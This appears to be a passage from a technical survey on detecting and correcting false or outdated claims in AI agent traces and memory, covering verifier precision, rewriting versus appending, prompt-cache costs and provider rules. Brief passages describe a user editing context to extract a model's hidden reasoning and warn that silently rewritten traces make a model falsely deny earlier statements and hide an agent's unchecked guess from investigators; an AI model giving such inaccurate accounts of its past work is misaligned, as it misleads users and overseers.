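*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined 133 runs in which Claude Haiku or Claude Sonnet acted on an outdated command or procedure. Before acting, the agents mentioned the instruction file in 2 runs and opened it in none. An outdated file location did no harm, because the tasks led the agents to the right file within two tool calls. Outdated lines were therefore most dangerous when the task didn't lead the agents to the current information.

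### Tracking what a claim rests on

Checking everything again before each step would take a lot of time and compute. A program can check less if it records which observation each claim came from. In the port example, it would store the hash of the configuration file next to the claim. When the agent edits the file at step 12, the hash changes and the program stops treating the claim as verified.

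A faulty claim is harder to find when it depends on another claim. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, describe an agent that checks whether a software library is safe to publish. The library, which uses a model signed with a digital key, passes the check. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory accurately records that the library passed, but neither that record nor the request mentions the key.

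In their tests, an object v passes at time t only if its own check holds and everything it rests on passes too:

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) and passₜ(u) for every u that v rests on.

The Tether system stores these links when the agent records a verdict, because the relevant information is usually in view then. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows the links. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the program changes the verdict from "passed" to "not established", and the agent runs the check again.

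In long simulated chats, an agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects whose failure lay upstream. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of them and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding all verdicts after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

The advantage depends on recording the links correctly. When the user described the relations in a different session from the verdicts, Tether's rate of unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Xu and colleagues note that a log of everything the model read is only a rough substitute for explicit links. An agent may read ten files and use one, and the log doesn't record which one it used.

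Once the links between statements are recorded, following them takes little compute. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) uses a model to turn each message of a conversation into entries in a dependency record. A program can then find what to withdraw in time proportional to the record's size, without calling a model. Building the record takes more compute, and the model can make mistakes in it.

When no links exist, a model can look for claims that a new observation might have overturned. In *TRACE* (2026), a scanner searches broadly for pairs of old and new statements, and a stricter verifier checks each pair against the original observations and their order. For example, a change of destination invalidates a recommendation for the old destination, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary.

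### Do memory systems notice invalid entries?

In ordinary conversation, people don't announce most changes in their circumstances. In a scenario from *STALE*, a user mentions cycling to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The two messages don't contradict each other, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models tested, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

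Gemini recognised a change far more often when a question asked about it directly than when the question took the old state for granted. The rates were 92% and 30% when the old and new messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, and 69% and 14% for knock-on changes like the broken leg. A verifier should therefore ask whether a claim still holds rather than ask for work that presupposes it.

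Dedicated memory systems often retrieved an entry that conflicted with new information but failed to update it. When new information reached LightMem, a system running on GPT-4o-mini, it retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. CUPMem, which decides separately on each affected entry whenever new information arrives, raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem still did worse than Gemini on questions that mentioned neither the old state nor the new one.

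An agent can avoid errors by rerunning checks instead of relying on its memory, so a low error rate doesn't prove that its memory system detects invalid entries. In Wang and colleagues' test, agents using the memory systems A-Mem and Graphiti published about 9% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 42% for agents using Mem0. But the A-Mem and Graphiti agents reran more than 80% of the checks, so their memories saved little work.

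### What each kind of verifier can detect

No single kind of verifier covers every faulty statement.

| Verifier | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver or proof checker | A step that doesn't follow, or a broken constraint | A false premise, or a mistake in translating the problem into formal terms |
| Tool, such as a test or a file read | A mismatch with the current state of whatever it measures | Anything it doesn't measure, including past states |
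| Retrieval | A claim that a reliable document contradicts | Private or very recent facts, and errors that its sources share |
| Another model | Contradictions, unsupported statements and missed requirements | Facts outside its input, and mistakes it shares with the first model |
| Person | A misread intention, or a fact that only the user knows | Small discrepancies in a long record |

In the port example, a solver can prove that a script calling 8080 will fail if the service listens only on 9090, but it can't determine which port the service actually uses. A web search may mislead, because the product's manual probably gives 8080 as the default. Another model can detect that nothing in the trace supports the claim, but it can't determine the right number from the trace alone. Running the command that lists open ports shows the right number in a second.

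A sensible verifier would use a model to pick out doubtful claims and a tool to check them. People are most useful for questions the tools can't check, such as whether the user wanted a port changed permanently or only for a test.

The port command prints 9090 in both versions of the example, so it can't show whether the statement at step 3 was false from the start or became stale at step 12. Because the two cases need different edits, the verifier also needs dated evidence, such as the agent's edit at step 12 or the saved history of the configuration file.

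## What if the verifier or the rewriter is wrong?

Suppose a trace contains 200 claims, 10 of which are false, and a verifier flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On average, it flags 9 false claims and 9.5 of the 190 true ones. If a rewriter replaces everything the verifier flags, about half of its edits change text that was correct.

A verifier's precision is the share of its flagged claims that really are false. It depends on how common false claims are as well as on the quality of the verifier:

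odds that a flagged claim is false = (share of false claims caught ÷ share of true claims rejected) × (number of false claims ÷ number of true claims).

In the example, this gives odds of (90 ÷ 5) × (10 ÷ 190) ≈ 0.95, slightly worse than even. If only 2 of the 200 claims were false, the same verifier's precision would be about 15%. If half were false, as in many benchmarks, it would be about 95%. A verifier can therefore perform very well in testing and still damage a mostly correct trace.

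Fake citations are rare, so a verifier can flag mostly real ones. If 2% of the references in a set of papers are fake, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are real, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer of the fakes, but 9.3% of the references it flags are fake, compared with 4.0% for GPT-5.1, because it flags far fewer real ones.

The right balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task found all 20 but also wrongly flagged 252 other reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged three or four (0.3% of the reviews without hallucinations). The Qwen detector would suit a journal where an editor reads every flagged review. An automatic rewriter should use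 a detector more like Claude, because it would edit every review that was wrongly flagged.

### Why a wrong rewrite is hard to notice

Suppose the service in the port example does listen on 8080, and the 9090 in the list of open ports belongs to another program. If the verifier misreads the list and appends "the port is 9090", the trace contains two port numbers, and the conflict gives the agent, or a person reading the trace, a reason to check. If a rewriter changes step 3 to 9090 instead, nothing marks the new number as doubtful. If it also changes the script and the firewall rule, the mistake is even harder to notice because every line agrees.

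The text a model writes after a wrong replacement may not reveal the error either. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B or the small ALLaM-2-7B had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. They replaced the wrong fact with either the right one or a different wrong one and had the model continue from there. The original answers contained later errors 92.5% of the time. In the 97 answers that allow a direct comparison, later errors appeared in 45% after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

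Part of the drop in later errors may have come from generating the text again, since the researchers had selected answers that contained such errors. The models also almost never knew the right answer, so they had little chance of noticing the swap. But a rewriter is most likely to work on facts the model doesn't know, and for those facts a drop in later errors is not evidence that the replacement was right.

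Keeping a copy of the original trace outside the context makes a wrong rewrite reversible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a source record that can't be changed, because the latest version alone isn't enough to reconstruct what an earlier rewrite removed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that without a record of where each entry came from, an auditor can inspect only its current value.

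*LEDGER* (2026) measured what overwriting loses by asking a model 93 questions about what had been true at an earlier date. The model answered 27 correctly with Mem0, a memory system that replaces old values in place, and 69 with LEDGER, a memory system designed to keep such changes traceable. It answered 74 correctly when it read the full history.

### When corrections introduce errors

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), people checked a verifier's rejections one by one. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart-disease guidelines from its own knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini then split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines, much as FactReasoner does. GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, for up to three rounds. Four ways of retrieving passages, each run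 three times, produced 1,920 final answers.

In the first round, the verifier rejected 606 claims. Only 284 of them (47%) contradicted the guidelines, which is close to the half in the opening calculation. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong to reject them. Of the remaining 87, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

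Many of these were the same claim in different runs. The researchers grouped them into 160 distinct claims and traced what happened to each.

| Outcome | Claim was false | Verifier was wrong | Other source or guideline version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 | 9 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Claim kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 2 |
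| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 26 |

The system corrected 38 of the 59 false claims (64%), but it also turned 15 correct claims into errors. Even a good rewriter could have made those 15 errors, because it was told to fix a problem that didn't exist and could comply only by changing something that was right. By this count, rewriting did more good than harm unless a new error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as an old one (38 ÷ 15). A new error could be that bad if it is much harder to notice.

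The system also weakened 36 claims until the verifier no longer rejected them, and only 8 of those had been false. A vaguer claim is safer than a wrong one, but making a correct claim vague can remove information a doctor needs, such as an exact threshold.

The verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 49 were errors and 27 were correct. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%), and another 26 were original false claims that the system had failed to fix.

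The 49 errors were in 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten. This overstates the reduction, because it compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counting claims in both cases, the number fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six.

The 49 also leave out errors that the verifier accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found 5 wrong. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The verifier may therefore have missed most of the errors.

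### Would a second opinion help?

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 check all 606 rejections against the same passages. It agreed with 234 of the 284 correct rejections, but also with 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. Rewriting only the claims that both models rejected would have raised the share of rewritten claims that were false from 47% to 61%, but it would have left 50 of the 284 false claims unchanged.

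Disagreement between the models was more useful for finding missed errors. Of the 100 accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, GPT-5.4 disputed 11, and 3 of those were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A reviewer with little time should start with the disputed claims.

Running the same verifier again also catches more errors. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 false claims, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. But a system that rewrites every claim flagged in any run will probably act on more false alarms. Claims that the verifier rejected under only one of the four retrieval methods were false 26% of the time, compared with 56% for those it rejected under all four. Repeated checks are therefore better for choosing which claims to examine further than for triggering rewrites.

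*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested open Qwen3.6 and Ministral models and reports that verifiers become more lenient when their context contains an earlier audit and repair. Each check, including a recheck after a repair, should therefore start in a new session that contains only the text and the evidence.

### Deleting, substituting or rewriting

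Besides rewriting a doubtful claim, a system can delete it or replace it with a passage from the source. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares these options on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers about given documents, with human annotations marking unsupported passages in the answers.

The researchers took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B estimated how likely the document was to support each claim, and the 3,014 claims below 50% went to repair. There were three methods:

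- Removal deleted every doubtful claim.
- Substitution replaced the claim with the closest passage from the document, or deleted it if that passage failed the checks.
- Rewriting had the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B write a new version. If that failed the checks, the program tried substitution and then deletion.

A replacement passed only if all its numbers, dates and names appeared in the document and the verifier accepted it. Three models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content.

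| | Unchanged | Removal | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims retained | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers judged unsupported by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers judged unsupported by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers judged unsupported by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked removal best and rewriting worst, but their percentages aren't very reliable. People found no unsupported claims in 176 of the answers, yet Qwen rated only 25.6% of those clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Qwen-2.5-32B was also the verifier, so it was partly grading its own decisions. The measure also favours removal, since an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. The researchers didn't test whether the repaired answers were still useful.

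Two examples show what can count as retained content. One claim said a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the document gave only the prison term. Removing the claim lost both facts, while rewriting it kept the supported prison term. In the other example, substitution replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence saying the menu was too scattered. This counts as retained content, although the original meaning is gone.

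Even the rewriting method deleted more claims than it rewrote. Of the 3,014 doubtful claims, it deleted 1,642, rewrote 913 in a form that passed the checks, and gave 459 a passage from the document.

Many of those claims had probably been fine. Among the claims that the researchers could match to human markings, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the verifier was often confidently wrong. Flagging only claims with less than a 10% estimated chance of support would have raised the 40% to just 46%, and lowered the share of unsupported claims caught from 86% to 79%.

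### Damage to text nobody flagged

If the rewriter outputs the whole text again, it can also damage passages that the verifier accepted, as the agent did to its list of lessons in the context collapse example. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this in 19 models by giving each one real documents and pairs of edits that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document.

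After ten such pairs, similarity to the original was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Around four fifths of the loss came from occasional failures in which a document's similarity fell by at least ten percentage points in a single pair of edits, rather than from small errors adding up. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to spot.

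These edits restructured entire documents, so the figures overstate the risk of changing one port number. Most models also handled Python code without loss. But giving four of the GPT models basic file-editing tools made their results worse, so tools alone don't guarantee a small edit. The program that inserts a replacement should also reject any change outside the flagged passage.

### Deciding which earlier interpretation to blame

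Sometimes no source can show which statement is wrong, as when a user rejects a proposed flight without saying why. Loci, the program that Morosini and colleagues used to repair games of Twenty Questions, was built for such cases.

Loci starts from a list of everything the user might want. If the user wants a particular flight, every recorded requirement that rules out that flight must be a misreading. The score of requirement i is therefore the total probability of the candidates that it excludes:

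cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) · [1 − ℓᵢ(x)].

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants candidate x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if x meets requirement i as recorded and 0 if it doesn't. To calculate b(x), Loci starts with the candidate's prior probability. It multiplies this by ρ for each requirement the candidate meets and by (1 − ρ) · q for each one it violates, where ρ is the assumed reliability of a recorded requirement and q is how likely that particular misreading would be. Loci then drops the rejected proposal and scales the rest to add up to 1.

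Suppose an assistant has recorded that the user wants a non-stop flight before 6 p.m. for under $300, but the user said "not before 6 p.m." There are five flights, and the user has just rejected flight A. If the flights have equal prior probabilities, ρ = 0.9 and q = 1, then each violated requirement makes a flight nine times less likely.

| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Requirements violated | Relative weight | Probability |
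|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 p.m. | 0 | $250 | None | Rejected | 0% |
| B | 7 p.m. | 0 | $280 | Time | 9 | 32% |
| C | 8 p.m. | 0 | $290 | Time | 9 | 32% |
| D | 2 p.m. | 1 | $200 | Non-stop | 9 | 32% |
| E | 9 p.m. | 1 | $220 | Time, non-stop | 1 | 4% |

The time requirement excludes flights B, C and E, so its score is (9 + 9 + 1) ÷ 28, or 68%. The non-stop requirement excludes D and E and scores 36%. The price limit excludes nothing and scores 0%. The scores add up to more than 100% because flight E would mean the assistant had made two mistakes, so it counts towards both the time and non-stop scores.

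Loci compares the highest score with two thresholds. It keeps the interpretation and resumes the task if the score is below the lower threshold, and removes the interpretation without asking if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score is in between, it verifies the interpretation, for example by asking the user. With thresholds of 20% and 80%, it would ask whether the flight has to leave before 6 p.m., remove the requirement when the user says no, and then consider the non-stop requirement. In the experiments, the researchers chose the thresholds that had led to the fewest extra turns on other examples.

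They first tested the scores in games with planted misinterpretations. When each interpretation had a 50% chance of being corrupted, Loci ranked a wrong one first in 74.4% of failed games. The best simpler method, which counts how many candidates become possible again when an interpretation is dropped, did so in 62.8%. When the chance was 10%, the two methods were nearly equal at 50.9% and 50.0%. Loci's advantage therefore comes from cases with several errors at once. High scores were also right more often than low ones, as the thresholds require.

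In the games where Llama 3.1 8B made its own mistakes, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best rival in each of four subject areas. Some of that gain came because Loci could remove an interpretation without verifying it first. When it had to verify every suspect interpretation, as most rivals did, it still needed 35% to 50% fewer extra turns.

Llama was much worse than Loci at finding Llama's mistakes. It needed an average of 21.2 extra turns when it chose which interpretation to verify, compared with 12.5 when Loci chose. This supports using an external verifier, although a stronger model might have been better at finding its own mistakes.

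Loci depends on assumptions that a long agent trace rarely satisfies. The list of candidates has to be finite and include what the user wants. That is possible with 27 animals or a hotel database, but nobody can list every reason a connection might fail. The user's wishes also have to stay the same, so Loci can't distinguish a claim that has become outdated from one that was always false. The experiments also assumed that verification was always right. A user who answers carelessly could make Loci remove a correct requirement or keep a wrong one.

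### When to rewrite, ask, flag or leave alone

A rewrite is justified when direct evidence contradicts a statement and supplies the right value. In the port example, the list of open ports is enough if it also names the program using each port. A model's opinion alone is not enough, since fewer than half of the claims the verifiers rejected in the cardiology and RAGTruth tests were false. If a mistake would be expensive, as with a payment, even a likely error is worth checking before anyone edits the record.

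Asking makes sense when a person or a tool can settle the matter and a wrong guess would cause more trouble than the question. Loci's middle range is a way to make this choice with numbers. The thresholds should depend on how easily the system can recover from a mistake. If the system removes a correct hotel preference, it has to ask one more question, but if it removes the only record of a test result, the test may have to be run again.

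If a claim is still doubtful after several checks, the system should flag it for a person instead of forcing a rewrite. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from doctors' notes, does this. Of its 4,033 claims, 367 went to a second stage of checking. The system kept its original label for 226 and changed it for 80. The other 61 went to human reviewers, mostly because the label was still switching back and forth after five rounds.

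A flag that the model will read should state the conflicting evidence, such as "the configuration file sets 9090", without judging the earlier statement. In small tests with 20 correct answers per model, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that telling a model it had "previously evaluated incorrectly" could make it abandon a correct answer. Criticizing the reasoning without that phrase caused no such reversals in the two models tested this way, including GPT-5.2.

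A system should leave a statement alone when the verifier merely found no support for it, unless something important depends on the statement. Repair may also be unnecessary if the agent can reread the source before it acts. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared updating stored notes with rereading the source, using short hospital records and two 7-billion-parameter models. On the held-out test patients, every system that stored and updated notes used at least twice as many tokens as one that reread the records each time.

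When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, stored notes became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents was still cheapest. The configuration file in the port example is short, so an agent can read it before each action that uses the port. It then doesn't need a perfect record of what the port used to be.

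## What speaks for leaving the error and its correction in view?

Even if the verifier and rewriter never made mistakes, a developer could have good reasons to leave an error in place and append a correction. Appending costs less, and the companies behind the leading models recommend it. Seeing an earlier failure may keep an agent from repeating it. Anyone who has read the original statement still believes it after a program changes the record without telling them.

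### What an edit costs

OpenAI describes its prompt cache as storing vectors the model has already computed for each token. Each token's vectors depend on all the text before it, so the model can't reuse the saved vectors for anything that comes after an edit.

Suppose an agent's trace is 100,000 tokens long, the false line is at token 20,000, and a note correcting it would take 100 tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2's prices as $0.20 per million tokens for reading text from the cache and $10 per million for processing new text and saving it for five minutes.

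- If the developer appends the note, the service reads 100,000 saved tokens for 2 cents and processes 100 new ones for a tenth of a cent.
- If the developer edits the line, the service reads the first 20,000 tokens for 0.4 cents and processes the other 80,000 for 80 cents.

In general, let n be the length of the trace, k the position of the edit, c the length of the note, w the price of processing and saving a token, and r the price of reading a saved one. If the edit doesn't change the length of the trace, then

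extra cost of editing = (n − k) · (w − r) − c · w.

That comes to about 78 cents here. The same calculation for other models uses Anthropic's prices and those in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

| Model | Append a note | Edit at token 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 cents | 80.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.1 cents | 80.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 cents | 40.4 cents |
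| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 cents | 20.2 cents |

Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) made this argument well known. Manus, which builds a general-purpose agent, advises developers to make the context append-only and not to change earlier actions or observations. At the time, uncached input for Claude Sonnet cost ten times as much as cached input. For Fable 5.2 it costs 40 times as much, so edits are now relatively more expensive.

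Agents are especially sensitive to this because they read far more than they write. According to ZenML's *Context Engineering Strategies for Production AI Agents*, Manus processes about 100 input tokens for every output token. At Fable 5.2's prices, 100 cached input tokens cost half as much as one output token, and 100 uncached ones cost 20 times as much.

The actual cost of an edit depends on what is in the cache. Anthropic's service saves a prompt only at marked points. From each mark in a new request, it searches back over at most 20 blocks, such as messages or tool results, for a saved beginning that still matches. In a long trace, the edit is usually more than 20 blocks back. Unless the developer has put another mark near it, the service processes all 100,000 tokens again, which costs a dollar.

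An edit also adds no cost if the saved text has already expired, which happens after five minutes without use, because the next request has to process the whole trace anyway. A developer can therefore hold back corrections that aren't urgent until the user returns from a break. Several edits in one request also cost no more than the one earliest in the trace would alone. In this example, ten separate edits at token 20,000 would add nearly $8, while ten edits made together would add 78 cents.

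Finding errors early saves money too. If the verifier rejects a line at token 95,000, editing it adds only about 5 cents.

The tokens that a rewrite saves can offset these costs. Output from Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, so the extra 78 cents would buy about 19,600 output tokens. An edit pays for itself if it keeps the agent from spending that many tokens on a false lead, such as a crash that never happened.

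If the repair also removes 30,000 tokens of useless debugging from the trace, the edit costs 48 cents more than appending, but every later request costs 0.6 cents less. The agent then has to make about 80 more requests before the developer breaks even. When most of the text is cached, the large reduction in what small models had to read in Choi and colleagues' test would therefore save less money than it seems to.

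The extra processing also helps, because the saved vectors for the later text no longer depend on the false line. Whether that is worth 78 cents depends on how much the old line still affects the model. It probably isn't worth it for a model that handles a single appended change without loss.

### What the providers allow

On some models, developers can no longer choose freely between rewriting a statement in place and appending a correction. Anthropic's service has long rejected changes to Claude's private reasoning, and on its newest models it also checks the text around that reasoning.

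The service returns each piece of reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer's program sends back with later requests. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that each block comes with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If someone corrects step 3 of the port example in place, every thinking block after step 3 fails the check and the request returns an error. The check applies to all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

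Editing a model's words can also be misused. Anthropic says a user could change the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning, which others could then use to train a competing model.

A second page titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, reduces the rule to "only add to a conversation". In *conversation state*, OpenAI similarly instructs developers to preserve the history behind any reasoning they send back, though they can assemble the history by hand.

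| Change to the context | Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI's Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | Allowed and recommended | Allowed and recommended |
| Edit an earlier message | Only without the reasoning that follows it | Developers assemble the history, but should not change what produced the reasoning they send back |
| Edit earlier reasoning | Not possible, since it is encrypted | Not possible, since it is encrypted |
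| Replace old history with a summary | Allowed | Allowed, but the summary is encrypted |

Developers editing an earlier message on Fable 5.2 can remove the later thinking blocks or have the service drop them. Claude then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* treats this as a stopgap, because dropping blocks can increase output tokens. The service must also reprocess the text.

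A bug at Anthropic gives some idea of what an agent loses when its earlier reasoning is removed. A program was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle, but it cleared the reasoning again on every turn. Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A single edit in place would do less damage, because new reasoning would accumulate afterwards, but an edit a fifth of the way into the trace would still remove the reasoning behind everything the agent had done after that point.

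Keeping the reasoning can also preserve the error. When the agent guessed 8080, its hidden reasoning probably contained the same guess, and later reasoning may have relied on it. No outside verifier can read this reasoning. If the service accepted the edited line together with the old reasoning, the visible trace would show 9090 while Claude could still read 8080. A complete repair therefore has to remove the later reasoning anyway. Anthropic likewise tells developers who remove secrets or injected text to remove every thinking block after the place where that material first appears.

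The method that did best in Choi and colleagues' test isn't available on Fable 5.2. It requires the model to continue a half-finished answer that someone has corrected, and Anthropic's service returns an error when a developer supplies the beginning of a reply. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have these limits, since they control everything the model reads.

Features that shorten a history can interfere with a correction. Anthropic's service can clear old tool calls and results, which its *Claude Platform* lists as context editing. In the port example, this could delete the list of open ports, a tool result, but keep the false statement at step 3.

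OpenAI's version of compaction raises a different problem because it replaces earlier text with an encrypted item that carries the important information forward but that, according to OpenAI, people aren't meant to interpret. A developer who calls the separate compaction service must pass its output on unchanged. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation in which the user's messages are kept word for word and the encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls and results.

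If the model's false claim about the port ends up in that item, an external verifier can't find it and a rewriter can't replace it. The developer can still append a correction or restart from a saved copy of the full history. A verifier should therefore run before compaction, while it can still read the text.

Appending has much better support than rewriting in place. A developer can add a system message, which carries their instructions, partway through a conversation. This leaves the earlier cached text intact, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends this method for updating instructions.

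A system message isn't suitable for every correction, though. If a verifier found its evidence on an unfamiliar web page, copying the page's text into a system message would give a stranger's words the developer's authority. Anthropic tells developers to use only tool results to send files that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust, and the same precaution makes sense for text from such a page.

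### Does a visible failure teach the agent anything?

Manus also has a reason unrelated to price for leaving errors in place. *Manus Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, recommends keeping an agent's failed action and its result in the context, despite the common impulse to clean up the trace by retrying the action, resetting the state or hiding the failure. A model with the failed action and its result in context should be less likely to repeat the mistake.

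This advice comes from building a product, not from a controlled comparison, and the closest experiments have mixed results. Gumaan's very small models became more likely to repeat a failed call once it was in their context, but the effect weakened as model size increased, so larger models might behave as Manus expects. However, the much larger Llama models in Jiang and colleagues' test also often returned to rejected answers.

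Pakhomov and colleagues' results are more favourable to Manus, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed far fewer tasks when the trace recorded a failed database change as a success. But the alternative in that experiment was a false record, so the results don't show how the models would have done with a short description of the failure instead of the original text.

Much of the disagreement between append-only developers and supporters of rewriting disappears once we separate failed actions from false claims. In the port example, "Ran the script: connection refused" is a true report of a failed action. The agent learns from that report and from the discovery that 8080 was wrong, but it learns nothing from rereading the false claim "The service listens on port 8080".

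A program can correct the claim and still keep a record of the failure, as long as it adds what the failure depended on. For example, "The first version of the script called the wrong port, and the connection was refused" is true and doesn't repeat the old number, and the agent can't mistake it for evidence against port 9090. In Gumaan's test, describing the failure instead of showing the exact call removed most of the extra repetition.

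The crash diagnosis at step 10 is harder to classify. The agent did reach that conclusion, and a record of it would stop the agent from investigating the same idea again. But "The service must be crashing on start-up" is false as written. The repaired trace could record that the agent looked for a crash and found that the port was the cause.

These findings count against deleting everything that looks like a mistake, and against rolling the agent back to the point where it made its guess with no record of what happened next. They don't require the complete original text to stay in the model's context.

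### What people have already read

Rewriting a false statement in place doesn't correct a user who has already read it. Suppose the user saw the statement at step 3 and entered port 8080 in their own monitoring program. That entry depends on the false claim, as the agent's script does, but repairing the agent's files won't fix it. If a program silently changes step 3, the user has no reason to check the entry. A correction appended to the conversation informs both the user and the model.

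The user may also ask later, "Didn't you tell me it was 8080?" If the earlier message has been rewritten to 9090, the model will probably deny it. That answer would be consistent with the model's context but false. This seems to me the most serious objection to silent rewriting, because a repair meant to remove one false statement has produced another, which the user can disprove with a screenshot.

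The replacement also appears under the model's name, although another component wrote it. If the rewriter was wrong, anyone investigating the problem would blame the model for an error it never made. *Who Flips?* found that attribution can affect the model too, so a wrong replacement attributed to the model might persuade it more than the same sentence from a tool.

The model may not notice the edit either. GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler in Huang and colleagues' test, but that change was very obvious. A model would be far less likely to notice one changed digit in a port number, so its failure to object doesn't show that it would have agreed with the edit.

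Investigators also need the original text because they have to know what the agent believed at step 7 to judge why it opened port 8080 in the firewall. A repaired trace could make it look as if the agent knew the right port from the beginning, hiding both the guess and the failure to open the configuration file. A company that wanted to prevent such guesses would then lack the example it needed. Overwriting also takes away much of a memory system's ability to answer questions about the past, as the comparison between Mem0 and LEDGER showed.

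Appending to the context is one way to preserve this evidence, but it isn't always enough, so an honest record needs to be kept outside the context. An append-only trace can still lose its early steps when the program compacts it, and if the summary is encrypted, people can't even read the text the model is working from.

### An unchanged log and a corrected view

A program can keep two versions of the trace. One is a log of every event, whose entries the program never overwrites. The other is the text for the model, which the program builds from the log before each request, applying the corrections made so far. The log also records each correction, with the old text, the new text, the evidence, the time and the component that made the change.

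For the port example, the two versions could look like this:

| Step | Log | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The service listens on port 8080. | The service listens on port 9090 (corrected at step 16). |
| 5 | Wrote a script that calls port 8080 every minute. | The health-check script calls port 9090 every minute (updated at step 16). |
| 7 | Opened port 8080 in the firewall. | The firewall allows port 9090 (updated at step 16). |
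| 9 | Ran the script: connection refused. | Ran the first version of the script, which called the wrong port: connection refused. |
| 10 | The service must be crashing on start-up. | Suspected a crash on start-up; the wrong port was the cause. |
| 15 | Listed the open ports: 9090. | Listed the open ports: 9090. |
| 16 | Replaced the claim at step 3, citing step 15. Changed the script and the firewall rule to 9090. Told the user. | Changed the script and the firewall rule to port 9090. The new script has not run yet. |

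The short notices in the right-hand column mark the text as no longer the original. They leave out the old number because repeating an old value can lead the model to use it again, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. The notice for the user should contain both numbers, for example: "I told you earlier that the service listens on port 8080. It listens on 9090. If you have used the old number anywhere else, please change it there."

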